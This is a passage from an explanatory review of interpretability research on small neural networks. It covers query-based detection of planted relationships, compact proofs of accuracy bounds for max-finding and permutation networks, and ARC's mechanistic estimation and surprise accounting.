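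With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, 5 of 6 at 1,217 weights and 4 of 6 at 3,457 weights. In the failed runs, it approximated the network around one typical patient and applied that approximation to all patients. With a tool that could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 21 further runs on networks with nothing planted, it raised no false alarms.

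The weights did not matter for this. Astra's tool included the weights in 27 of the 39 successful runs, and in the other 12 it only returned the network's prediction for any patient Astra made up. The relationship in Astra's formula was 0.97 to 1.10 times as strong as in the network when Astra lacked the weights, and 0.85 to 1.11 times as strong when it had them. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program that used only predictions found nearly the same group in under a second, although the researchers had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

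The result is less surprising because every question that Liu and Yang scored in these tests was about inputs and outputs. They asked which patients the network rates as high-risk and by how much, and enough well-chosen queries can answer that. The five frequencies of the modular addition network could be found from its logits for the same reason. Nobody asked Astra how the hidden units produce the threshold, which predictions alone can't reveal. The planted relationships were also smooth or affected a sizable group (the women farmers were about 4% of patients), so the study doesn't show whether queries would find a fault that only a few unusual inputs trigger. A network with twenty inputs, eleven of them continuous, has too many possible patients to test them all.

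Liu and Yang compare their findings with a study by Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in which Opus 5.5 named a planted flaw in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy-planning networks from their weights alone. Reading the weights worked better than querying in that study, but the model could make only a limited number of requests and had no tools. Liu and Yang conclude that the amount of computation and number of queries allowed determine how well a model does, whether or not it can see the weights. If they are right, weights are most useful to someone who can't run the network often enough.

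## Proofs that cost less than running every input

Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long because it contains a forward pass for each input. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of their networks to write shorter proofs. These proofs give an accuracy bound instead of the exact accuracy. The bound is a proven minimum for the share of inputs the network answers correctly. A proof is compact if it takes less computation than running every input.

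### A program that never overstates the accuracy

A compact proof combines a program with a mathematical argument about the program. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. The argument shows that, for any weights at all, this number is no higher than the network's accuracy:

program(weights) ≤ accuracy(weights)

To get a bound for a particular network, a researcher runs the program on that network's weights and records every step. The argument is short and covers every network of the same design, so the record makes up almost the whole proof. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of FLOPs the program uses.

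Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false bound. The explanation only determines which calculations the program skips. If it doesn't fit the network, the program returns a bound far below the true accuracy, possibly 0. Wu and colleagues' program takes the explanation as a separate input, and they explicitly require the bound to hold for any explanation. Otherwise someone could supply the claim that the network is always right as the explanation, and the program could repeat it.

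Two programs can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. One returns 0 for every network, which is valid but useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but it takes the most compute. An explanation helps if it leads to a program that takes much less compute than running every input and still returns a bound close to the accuracy.

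Explanations usually leave out small parts of a network. A researcher running an experiment might replace those parts with zeros or averages and see whether the network still works. That isn't enough for a proof, because the real values could hurt the network's performance more than the averages do. A proof instead assumes that, on each input, the unexplained parts take the worst values they could have. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

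For example, if the explained part of a network puts the correct logit 5 ahead of its closest rival, and the unexplained part can change this lead by at most 3, the network's answer must be correct. If the unexplained part could change the lead by 6, the program would have to count the input as wrong, although the network may well answer it correctly.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' main example is the network described earlier, which takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of these networks, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones.

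The network gives its answer at the position of the last number. The attention head assigns a score to each of the four numbers and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A number's share is proportional to e raised to its score. The weights also assign each number t a list of 64 logits, which can be called copy(t). The network's output is approximately the average of the four lists, weighted by the shares:

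logits ≈ share₁ · copy(t₁) + share₂ · copy(t₂) + share₃ · copy(t₃) + share₄ · copy(t₄)

Two small contributions complete the sum. One comes directly from the last number, and the other depends on the positions of the numbers.

Gross and colleagues read the weights of one network to find out how this formula produces the maximum, and found that larger numbers get more attention. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, whatever the last number is, so a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. In the sequence (12, 40, 37, 5), the 40 gets about 97.6% of the attention, the 37 gets about 2.4%, and the other two get almost none.

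They also found that the head copies the number it attends to. The highest logit in copy(40) is the one for 40, and the same is true for nearly all numbers above 6. The other logits are lower by about 22 on average. For the smallest numbers, a different logit can be higher, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

Measurements on the other 150 networks showed the same pattern. This explanation is not yet a proof, because the attention shares are never exactly 100% and 0%, and the small contributions might matter on some sequences.

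### Why three different numbers are enough

The explanation makes it possible to check far fewer sequences. Consider all sequences whose largest number is m and whose last number is q, and pick some wrong answer c. The network prefers m to c if the logit for c minus the logit for m is negative. Multiplying this difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so we can multiply it by the total that the head divides by to turn scores into shares. Leaving aside the effect of position, the result is a plain sum, which can be called the balance:

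balance = u(t₁) + u(t₂) + u(t₃) + u(t₄)

Each u(t) depends on the number t and on m, q and c, but not on the other numbers in the sequence. The network prefers m to c if the balance is negative.

Now let x and y be the two remaining numbers. The balance for the sequence with both x and y is the average of two simpler ones:

balance(m, x, y, q) = ½ · balance(m, x, x, q) + ½ · balance(m, y, y, q)

If both balances on the right are negative, the one on the left is negative too. So if the network is right on (40, 12, 12, 5) and on (40, 37, 37, 5), it must also be right on (40, 12, 37, 5). The program therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number, and at most one other.

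Gross and colleagues prove a version of this that includes the effect of position. For each combination of the three numbers, their program assumes the worst possible order for the network. This leaves about 179,000 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million sequences. The program also multiplies the weights together in advance and reuses the resulting few tables for every combination. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

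The program then counts the sequences that the checks cover. Suppose the largest number is 40, it appears once, and the last number is 12. The two other numbers can each be anything from 0 to 39, and the 40 can be in any of three places, which makes 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences. If 36 of the 40 smaller numbers pass the check, the program certifies 3 × 36² = 3,888 sequences. It counts the other 912 as wrong because each contains at least one number that failed the check, although the network may answer many of them correctly.

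On average across the networks, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953, while the true accuracy is 0.9992. The proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs, while running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion). Each network correctly answers about 770,000 sequences that the proof can't certify.

### Shorter proofs with lower bounds

A program that takes less compute than the cubic proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to rely more on the explanation. If all the other numbers are at least a few steps below the largest, the head gives them little attention, so the program can assume the worst about what the head copies from them without checking each one. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5 steps. When the next-largest number is closer than that, the program counts the sequence as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined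 most closely, this rule counted about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong.

Worst-case assumptions can weaken the bound further because, to save time, the program considers only two numbers at once and adds up worst cases that it found separately. Those worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose f and g depend on the same number, f ranges from 0 to 10, and g always equals −f. Their sum is always 0, but adding the lowest f (0) to the lowest g (−10) gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before they look for the worst case. In one family of proofs, this raised the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with the same amount of computation.

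They compared 102 proofs in total. The table shows some of them, with FLOPs rounded to the nearest power of two and bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Gap rule, with averaging | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Gap rule, without averaging | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Gap rule, with the cheapest limits on small errors | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

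Some proofs of about the same length guarantee almost nothing, and one variant gave an average bound of 0.0000034. At this length, the bound depends mostly on how well the proof's simplifications match the network. Many of the shorter proofs replace the full table of attention scores with a single pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number. Networks whose scores fit that pattern more closely tended to get higher bounds from the same proof.

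Across all 102 proofs, those that rely more on the explanation tend to give weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because these proofs are also shorter, and a shorter account of a network usually loses more detail.

Each proof still has to look up the numbers that its explanation doesn't account for. Enumeration has to look up every logit for every sequence, which is 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs an estimated 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs need between 2¹² and 2¹³. These counts are far smaller than the complete table of logits, but the network has only about 2¹³ weights, so these accounts are roughly as long as the network itself. The explanation does reduce the computation needed to check the network on all inputs.

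The FLOP counts leave out the computation needed to find a proof. The program receives the gaps in advance and only verifies them. Gross and colleagues say that their simple search for the gaps takes longer than running every input, although they expect it to be easy to speed up. The time researchers spent working out the explanation doesn't count toward the proof's length either, but they had to do this work only once, and the same programs then produced bounds for all 151 networks.

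### Twenty numbers

With four numbers, running every input is feasible and gives a better answer than any of the shorter proofs. With longer sequences, it quickly becomes impossible, while the cubic proof takes hardly any more computation because it still checks only three different numbers at a time. Gross and colleagues applied the cubic proof to networks trained to find the largest of five, ten and twenty numbers.

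| Numbers in the sequence | FLOPs to run every input | FLOPs for the cubic proof | Average accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.9992 (exact) | 0.953 |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.9990 (estimated) | 0.941 |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.9988 (estimated) | 0.914 |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.995 (estimated) | 0.884 |

The cubic proof for twenty numbers runs in under two minutes. It guarantees that the networks correctly answer, on average, at least 88.4% of the 2¹²⁰ possible sequences, which are too many to test with any available computing power.

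The accuracies in the last three rows, though, are estimates from samples, and they are much closer to the truth than the bounds. If a network's true accuracy is 99.5%, a test on 10,000 random sequences will usually come within about 0.14 percentage points of it. Someone who only wants to know how the network does on random sequences learns more from that test than from the guarantee of 88.4% accuracy.

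The guarantee is more useful when the inputs aren't random, because a sampled accuracy applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. The program behind the proof groups the sequences, for example by their largest and last numbers, and calculates a bound for each group. Gross and colleagues point out that these bounds can be combined for any mix of valid sequences, including one that an opponent has chosen. But an opponent who knows the proof could choose only sequences from the 11.6% that it doesn't certify, and then the guarantee would be worthless, even if the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

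### Composing rearrangements of five objects

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to test competing explanations of the same networks. The networks have one layer of neurons and no attention heads, and they compose two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks through representations, which assign a grid of numbers to each rearrangement so that multiplying two grids corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. They proposed that the network multiplies these grids, but didn't explain how the neurons do it. Stander and colleagues (2024), whose account Wu and colleagues also examine, found instead that each neuron treats whole families of rearrangements alike, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. If the correct answer isn't in a neuron's family, the neuron raises the scores of the answers outside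 that family.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both patterns. Four objects can be matched to the four corners of a tetrahedron, so that every rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Five objects work the same way with a five-cornered figure in four-dimensional space. Neurons correspond to pairs of corners, and a full set covers all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. When the contributions of all the pairs are added, the logit for a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one.

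The formula for modular addition gives each answer c a score that depends only on a + b − c. If a network follows this formula exactly, every input has the same set of logits in a different order, so one forward pass is enough to find the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong answer on all 14,400 inputs.

A trained network only approximates this structure, so the program works in steps:

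1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's margin with one forward pass.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 trained networks. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average and found an average accuracy of 100%. The program took 0.75 seconds, about a third as long. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for roughly half of them it guaranteed only 0%.

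Saving a second and a half has little practical value, but the program's advantage would grow with the size of the task. The work of enumeration rises with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the program's work rises with the square. Six objects have 720 rearrangements, six times as many as five objects, so with the same number of neurons, enumeration would take 216 times as much work and the program 36 times as much.

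The zeros are more informative than the time saved. All the networks answered essentially every input correctly, so their accuracy gave no reason to suspect that they worked differently from one another. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with low bounds and found that many didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons for different pairs of corners lacked the common direction that the explanation requires. In others, some pairs were missing. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither problem. A complete table of logits would have given some warning, because the networks without a common direction also had a higher loss, but it wouldn't have shown the cause.

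Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues. Its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues accept that the explanation describes a real pattern in the neurons, and the 0% bound doesn't show that it is false. The program assumed the worst about everything the explanation left open, and the explanation left too much open for a useful bound. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a program. A bound of 0% is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a high bound is strong evidence for one.

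The new explanation also accounts for a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Two of the representations of these rearrangements use grids of the same size, but the networks learn one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest figure for the one learned more often has 5 corners and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest figure for the other has 10 corners and needs 100. Across all the representations, the smaller this figure is, the more often the networks learn the representation.

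### A layer of neurons as an approximate integral

The networks that find the largest number have no neurons, which are the hardest part of a network to describe compactly. Yip and colleagues worked on describing neurons compactly in the fixed-attention networks that add modulo 59. The neuron layer in these networks doubles the frequency of a wave. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this by running the layer on every input but hadn't explained it.

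Yip and colleagues explain the doubling as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. Every neuron has its own phase, a shift that determines where on the wave it responds most strongly. For nearly every neuron, the phase of its output weights is twice the phase of its input weights. This makes the neuron's contribution the area of one rectangle, with a height equal to the curve's value at the neuron's phase and a width determined by the sizes of its weights.

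The core of the calculation is an integral over all phases φ from 0 to π:

∫ |cos(t − φ)| · cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2t)

The input wave has angle t and the result has angle 2t, so the integral doubles the angle. A rough estimate with four rectangles shows how a few neurons can do this. Each rectangle has width π/4, and the phases are 0, π/4, π/2 and 3π/4. At these phases, cos(2φ) is 1, 0, −1 and 0, so two rectangles disappear and the others give

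(π/4) · (|cos t| − |sin t|)

Apart from the factor in front, this is the simple formula that Zhong and colleagues offered as an illustration. At t = 0 it gives 0.785, while the exact value is 0.667. With eight evenly spaced rectangles, the estimate is 0.693. The trained network has 512 neurons spread over four main frequencies, so it has many more than eight rectangles per frequency, though their widths are uneven.

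A neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its output is half the input plus half the input's absolute value. The formula above covers the absolute-value term. The half-input term contributes nothing to the exact integral, and because it is a weighted sum, Yip and colleagues can describe it compactly and separately.

This explanation gives a limit on the layer's error without running any inputs. The curve can't rise or fall by more than 2 for each unit of φ, so the error in a rectangle's height is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the total applies to every input. Yip and colleagues add another term because the output phases are not exactly double the input phases. The table gives the error as a fraction of the integral's average size for each main frequency in one network.

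| | Frequency 12 | Frequency 18 | Frequency 21 | Frequency 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven limit, from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The proven limits are between about 11 and 16 times as large as the actual errors. Yip and colleagues count any value below 1 as meaningful. The limits are loose because errors from regions where the rectangles are too crowded partly cancel errors from neighboring regions where they are too sparse, and the researchers have no computationally efficient way to account for this. The limits apply only to the output of the neuron layer, so unlike the bounds in the other two studies, they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the network.

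To check whether the finding was general, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output. These networks had 358 main frequencies, and for 295 of those the actual errors were all below 0.1. The typical proven limit for those 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a naive calculation that doesn't use the integral. The explanation therefore fits most of these 100 networks, but Yip and colleagues did not test the other third or so of the 151 this way.

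### What a loose bound is worth

In all three studies, the researchers could run every input, so they already had an exact figure when they calculated the looser one. Gross and colleagues chose the easiest case on purpose. Formal proofs take a lot of computation, and the researchers wanted to find out whether reasoning about a network can ever take less than testing it on every input. Choosing a domain small enough to enumerate let them measure exactly how far each proof's figure falls short of the true one. Their results with twenty numbers show that the cubic proof also works where enumeration doesn't, but only for a task with a one-line specification and a network with a single attention head.

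Enumeration also accounts for rounding errors, while Gross and colleagues treat the calculations as exact and leave those errors to future work. Jia and Rinard exploited a similar gap between exact and rounded arithmetic with their altered pictures.

Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight. They knew how their network found the largest number before they wrote a proof. The later studies did gain new insight. Yip and colleagues discovered the integral while looking for a description of the neurons that they could check with little computation, and Wu and colleagues say they found the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds. Careful study of the neurons might have led to the same discoveries without any proofs. But the proofs made it hard to stop early, since an explanation that sounded complete could still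 yield a bound of 0%.

This makes compact proofs useful for grading explanations, even when nobody needs the accuracy figure. Topos Institute slides on the work of Gross and his collaborators mention automation as one reason to want such a measure. If an AI system wrote explanations of networks, people would need a way to check them without trusting the system. The previous section described a language model that confidently named the wrong classes after reading a network's weights. An explanation like that might sound plausible to a reader, but a valid program couldn't turn it into a high bound on accuracy. Someone would still have to specify the correct outputs, and the check would measure only how well the explanation accounts for accuracy.

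### Small errors that compound

Small unexplained errors can add up to large ones under worst-case assumptions, which is a major obstacle to shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a network with one attention head. They calculate the table of attention scores by multiplying four grids of weights. Each grid consists of one or two simple patterns, which they can explain, and a remainder that looks like random noise. Multiplying everything out gives 36 combinations. Of these, 35 are simple and one contains only the remainders.

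The program needs a limit on how much this last combination can change the difference between the scores of two numbers. Computing the combination in full gives the exact value, but it takes more work than the shortest proofs allow. The slides compare this value with cheaper ways of limiting it:

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and measure | about 1.8 (exact) |
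| Double the largest entry of the full product | about 2.0 |
| Multiply the remainders in part, then assume the worst | about 5.7 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | about 97 |

On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. A change of 1.8 is therefore too small to affect which of two numbers gets more attention, while a change of 97 equals about 14 steps. With that limit, the program can't rule out that the head pays more attention to 27 than to 40, and it has to count most such sequences as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a proof that used the limit of 5.7 guaranteed an accuracy of 0.78. Another proof, which used the limit of 97 and a treatment of the last number's direct contribution that took less computation, guaranteed only 0.29.

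The real errors stay small because they point in different directions and mostly cancel, but the worst-case calculation assumes that they all point the same way at every step. A proof that avoids this assumption would have to show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. They tested how closely the remainders resemble noise by replacing their entries with random ones. This lowered the limit from 1.8 to about 1.3, a larger difference than chance would normally produce, so the remainders may contain some structure that the explanation misses.

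Larger networks make the problem worse because they have many more multiplications. The slides list exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems. Gross and colleagues reply that proofs are hard to write because the networks are hard to understand. In their view, researchers who understood a large network well enough could prove things about it, so if they can't, their explanation is incomplete.

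That is convincing for the networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, where a low bound exposed a real gap. It is less convincing when the unexplained part is noise. A physicist can explain the pressure of a gas without proving that its molecules will never all gather in one corner. Similarly, "the remainders are random, so they mostly cancel" may be a good explanation of why the attention scores are accurate, even though it doesn't support a worst-case proof.

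The slides suggest getting around the problem by training the network further, sampling, or using heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates what the unexplained parts typically do, without guaranteeing the result. The next section covers this approach.

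## Estimating behavior from weights instead of sampling

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, supported the study by Gross and colleagues but then chose a different goal. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), they described problems with provable guarantees and proposed doing without such guarantees. They want a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of a network's average output deduced from its weights without generalizing from sampled inputs.

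Such an estimate avoids the worst-case assumptions that compound in proofs, but it has no guarantee, so it can be too high or too low. ARC also released a draft by Gabriel Wu that applies this approach to the network that finds the largest of several numbers.

### Deducing instead of generalizing

Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. We estimate from a rough argument about its weights that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

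If we treat the 100 inputs as a random sample, our new estimate of the average is 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which uses this example for strings of any length, gives a mechanistic estimate of 100 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. We know the output on 100 inputs, but we keep the earlier estimate of 0 for the other million because nothing we found in the weights connects them to those 100.

This rule seems perverse, since almost anyone would bet on 1, and ARC's researchers agree that random samples are usually representative. They object that a sample shows only that the outputs have some common reason, without identifying it. If the network really does return 1 on every input, they expect that there is a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation is allowed to return 1. The rule is most useful for a network that behaves differently on inputs people haven't tested. ARC's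 *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) extends it to every part of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they do so on any others.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" beyond this rule. An estimator may run the network on any number of inputs, chosen at random or not, as long as it doesn't use the results to draw conclusions about the other inputs. Testing every input gives an exact result and leaves no other inputs to draw conclusions about, so it counts as a mechanistic method, though it takes a lot of computation.

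### How structure saves computation

*Competing with sampling* includes an example in which knowledge of a network's structure saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case where all three conditions hold. Separately measuring how often each condition holds takes about 3 million runs in total, and multiplying the three frequencies gives an estimate of how often they hold together.

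This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If all three hold together on one input in a billion, the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion, and 3 million runs would probably not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network, and it is easy to assume independence wrongly even in a tiny circuit. For example, suppose a circuit takes three random bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs 1 if both "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are true. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both pairs and the circuit only needs three bits to be 1. An explanation that accounts for the shared bit corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

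Knowing a network's structure can also reduce the number of inputs we need to run when there are too many to enumerate. Consider a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. We need about 10,000 random samples to tell 49% from 50%. If we can prove from the circuit's structure that only the first 10 bits affect the output, we can run all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

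### The matching sampling principle

Running a network on N random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with a squared error of about

variance of the output ÷ N

ARC's researchers conjecture that for every network design, some mechanistic program estimates the network's behavior at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. The program receives the weights and an explanation of them that can't be much longer than the list of weights.

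The first version had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. To close it, the revised version splits the input into two parts. A random draw fixes one part, and the program has to estimate the average over the other. The explanation has to be written before the draw, so it must contain something that helps with most draws.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games. They would reason from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies. The argument for the conjecture is that sampling checks things blindly, so deliberately choosing what to check should never do worse.

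ARC's researchers aim only to match sampling because some of a network's behavior has no structure to exploit. If the program has time for only 512 of the 1,024 combinations in the example above, its squared error is on the order of 1/512, which is not much better than sampling. But the researchers expect a program that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

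Estimating a network's behavior from its weights matters when there are too many possible inputs to test, or when an output is so rare that no sample contains it. ARC also uses this approach on small networks to grade explanations by how good an estimate they support.

### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate even if the explanation behind it is incomplete. To judge completeness, ARC's researchers count bits of surprise. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit and an event with a chance of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. They add up two amounts:

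total surprise = surprise in the checks that the explanation relies on + surprise left in the network's performance, given the explanation

Without an explanation, all the surprise is in the network's behavior. Someone who knew nothing about a network that adds modulo 113 would give it a 1 in 113 chance of adding each pair correctly, so a perfect score on all 12,769 pairs would carry about 87,000 bits of surprise. Testing every input moves those bits from the behavior to the explanation but doesn't lower the total, because each correct answer is itself a surprising check.

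By this measure, an explanation is complete if the total is as low as the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks supplies 10 bits. Training supplies many more. We usually can't count them, but they can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, in 2026. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network in this family that ARC's researchers analyze has two neurons and ten weights. It reads a list of two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

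The researchers' analysis also gave them a version that never makes a mistake, which shows how the method works. Call the numbers x and y. The two neurons, u and v, first read x:

u = max(x, 0)  and  v = max(−x, 0)

Then they read y together with their own earlier values:

new u = max(y − u + v, 0)  and  new v = max(−y + u − v, 0)

The score for the first position is new u minus new v, and the score for the second position is new v minus new u. Since u − v equals x, the score for the first position is y − x, which is positive when x is the smaller number. For the list (3, 1), u is 3 and v is 0. The new u is 0 and the new v is 2, so the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly points to the second position.

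The trained network has the same layout, but its weights are slightly off. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. Its inputs can be any real numbers, so a complete table is impossible. ARC's researchers enumerated linear regions instead, which are sets of inputs on which the same neurons are switched on. Within such a region, the network is just a weighted sum. Two neurons used twice could be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but only six occur. They divide the plane of all pairs (x, y) into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

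p · x − q · y

where p and q are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever x is larger than y and negative whenever y is larger.

Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x = y. There it's enough to know which of p and q is larger. If x is positive and y is larger than x, for instance, p < q guarantees the right answer. The other two wedges contain the line, so the network has to switch its answer exactly on it, which requires p = q. In the trained network, p and q agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ = 2,048. The network therefore switches along a slightly tilted line and makes a mistake on the inputs between the two lines. Across both wedges, the angle between the lines adds up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full turn is 2π radians. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the share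 of inputs that the network gets wrong is

1 ÷ (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

Estimating the error rate from the weights takes a handful of operations and comes very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
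| Which of p and q is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That p and q agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is practically exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC's researchers think that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization behind the network, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. They are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. That conclusion depends on some judgment, because nobody measured the bits of optimization, and counting one bit for each sign assumes that positive and negative weights were initially equally likely.

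### Why the method fails on longer lists

Checking one region at a time works for two numbers because there are only six regions. Each further number adds another round of neurons, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Another network in the family reads ten numbers with 16 neurons, so it has 160 on-or-off states and at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of them. Most of these can't occur, but the network's 432 weights take up only about 14,000 bits. An explanation that uses even one bit per region soon adds more surprise than the weights could account for, and it also takes far more computation than sampling.

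ARC's researchers got one step beyond the ten-weight network, to one with 32 weights that finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Its approximate symmetries reduced the number of checks they needed. They built two estimates of its accuracy that roughly match the efficiency of sampling. Because a single estimate can be right by luck, they confirmed this on copies of the network with noise added to the weights. They say they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis again let them construct a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

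The 432-weight network has an accuracy of 95.3%, and they don't understand it. They do know what some of its neurons compute. Two of them, here called A and B, follow these rules, approximately, each time the network reads a number x:

new A = max(A + B, 0)  and  new B = max(x − A − B, 0)

For the list 3, 1, 5, A goes from 0 to 3 and stays there, while B goes from 3 to 0 to 2. Their sum is 3, 3, then 5, which is the largest number so far at each step. Three more neurons track similar maximums, two of which leave out one of the earlier numbers. This is useful because if the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest.

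This accounts for five of the 16 neurons, and most of the others are more densely connected. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that uses 22 neurons to store the ten maximums found by leaving out each number in turn, and it reaches 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the neurons in their design. They also didn't track the errors in their approximations, which are larger for the more complex neurons. As a result, they can't deduce from the weights that the trained network's accuracy is about 95%. A test on 10,000 random lists takes a fraction of a second and usually comes within half a percentage point of the true accuracy.

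The Alignment Research Center has posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo networks. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so the center treats fully understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

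### Networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed how to take a particular network with random weights and estimate its average output from those weights, without running it. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of neurons, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

The average output of a single neuron is simple to calculate. Suppose the neuron receives two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

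The next layer is harder to analyze because its inputs are the outputs of other neurons. These are zero half the time, so they are not normally distributed, and they are correlated because they share inputs. The method describes them by their cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants, such as three-way correlations, measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and works out those of each layer from the layer before. Multiplying by the weights is exact, but passing through the neurons requires an approximation.

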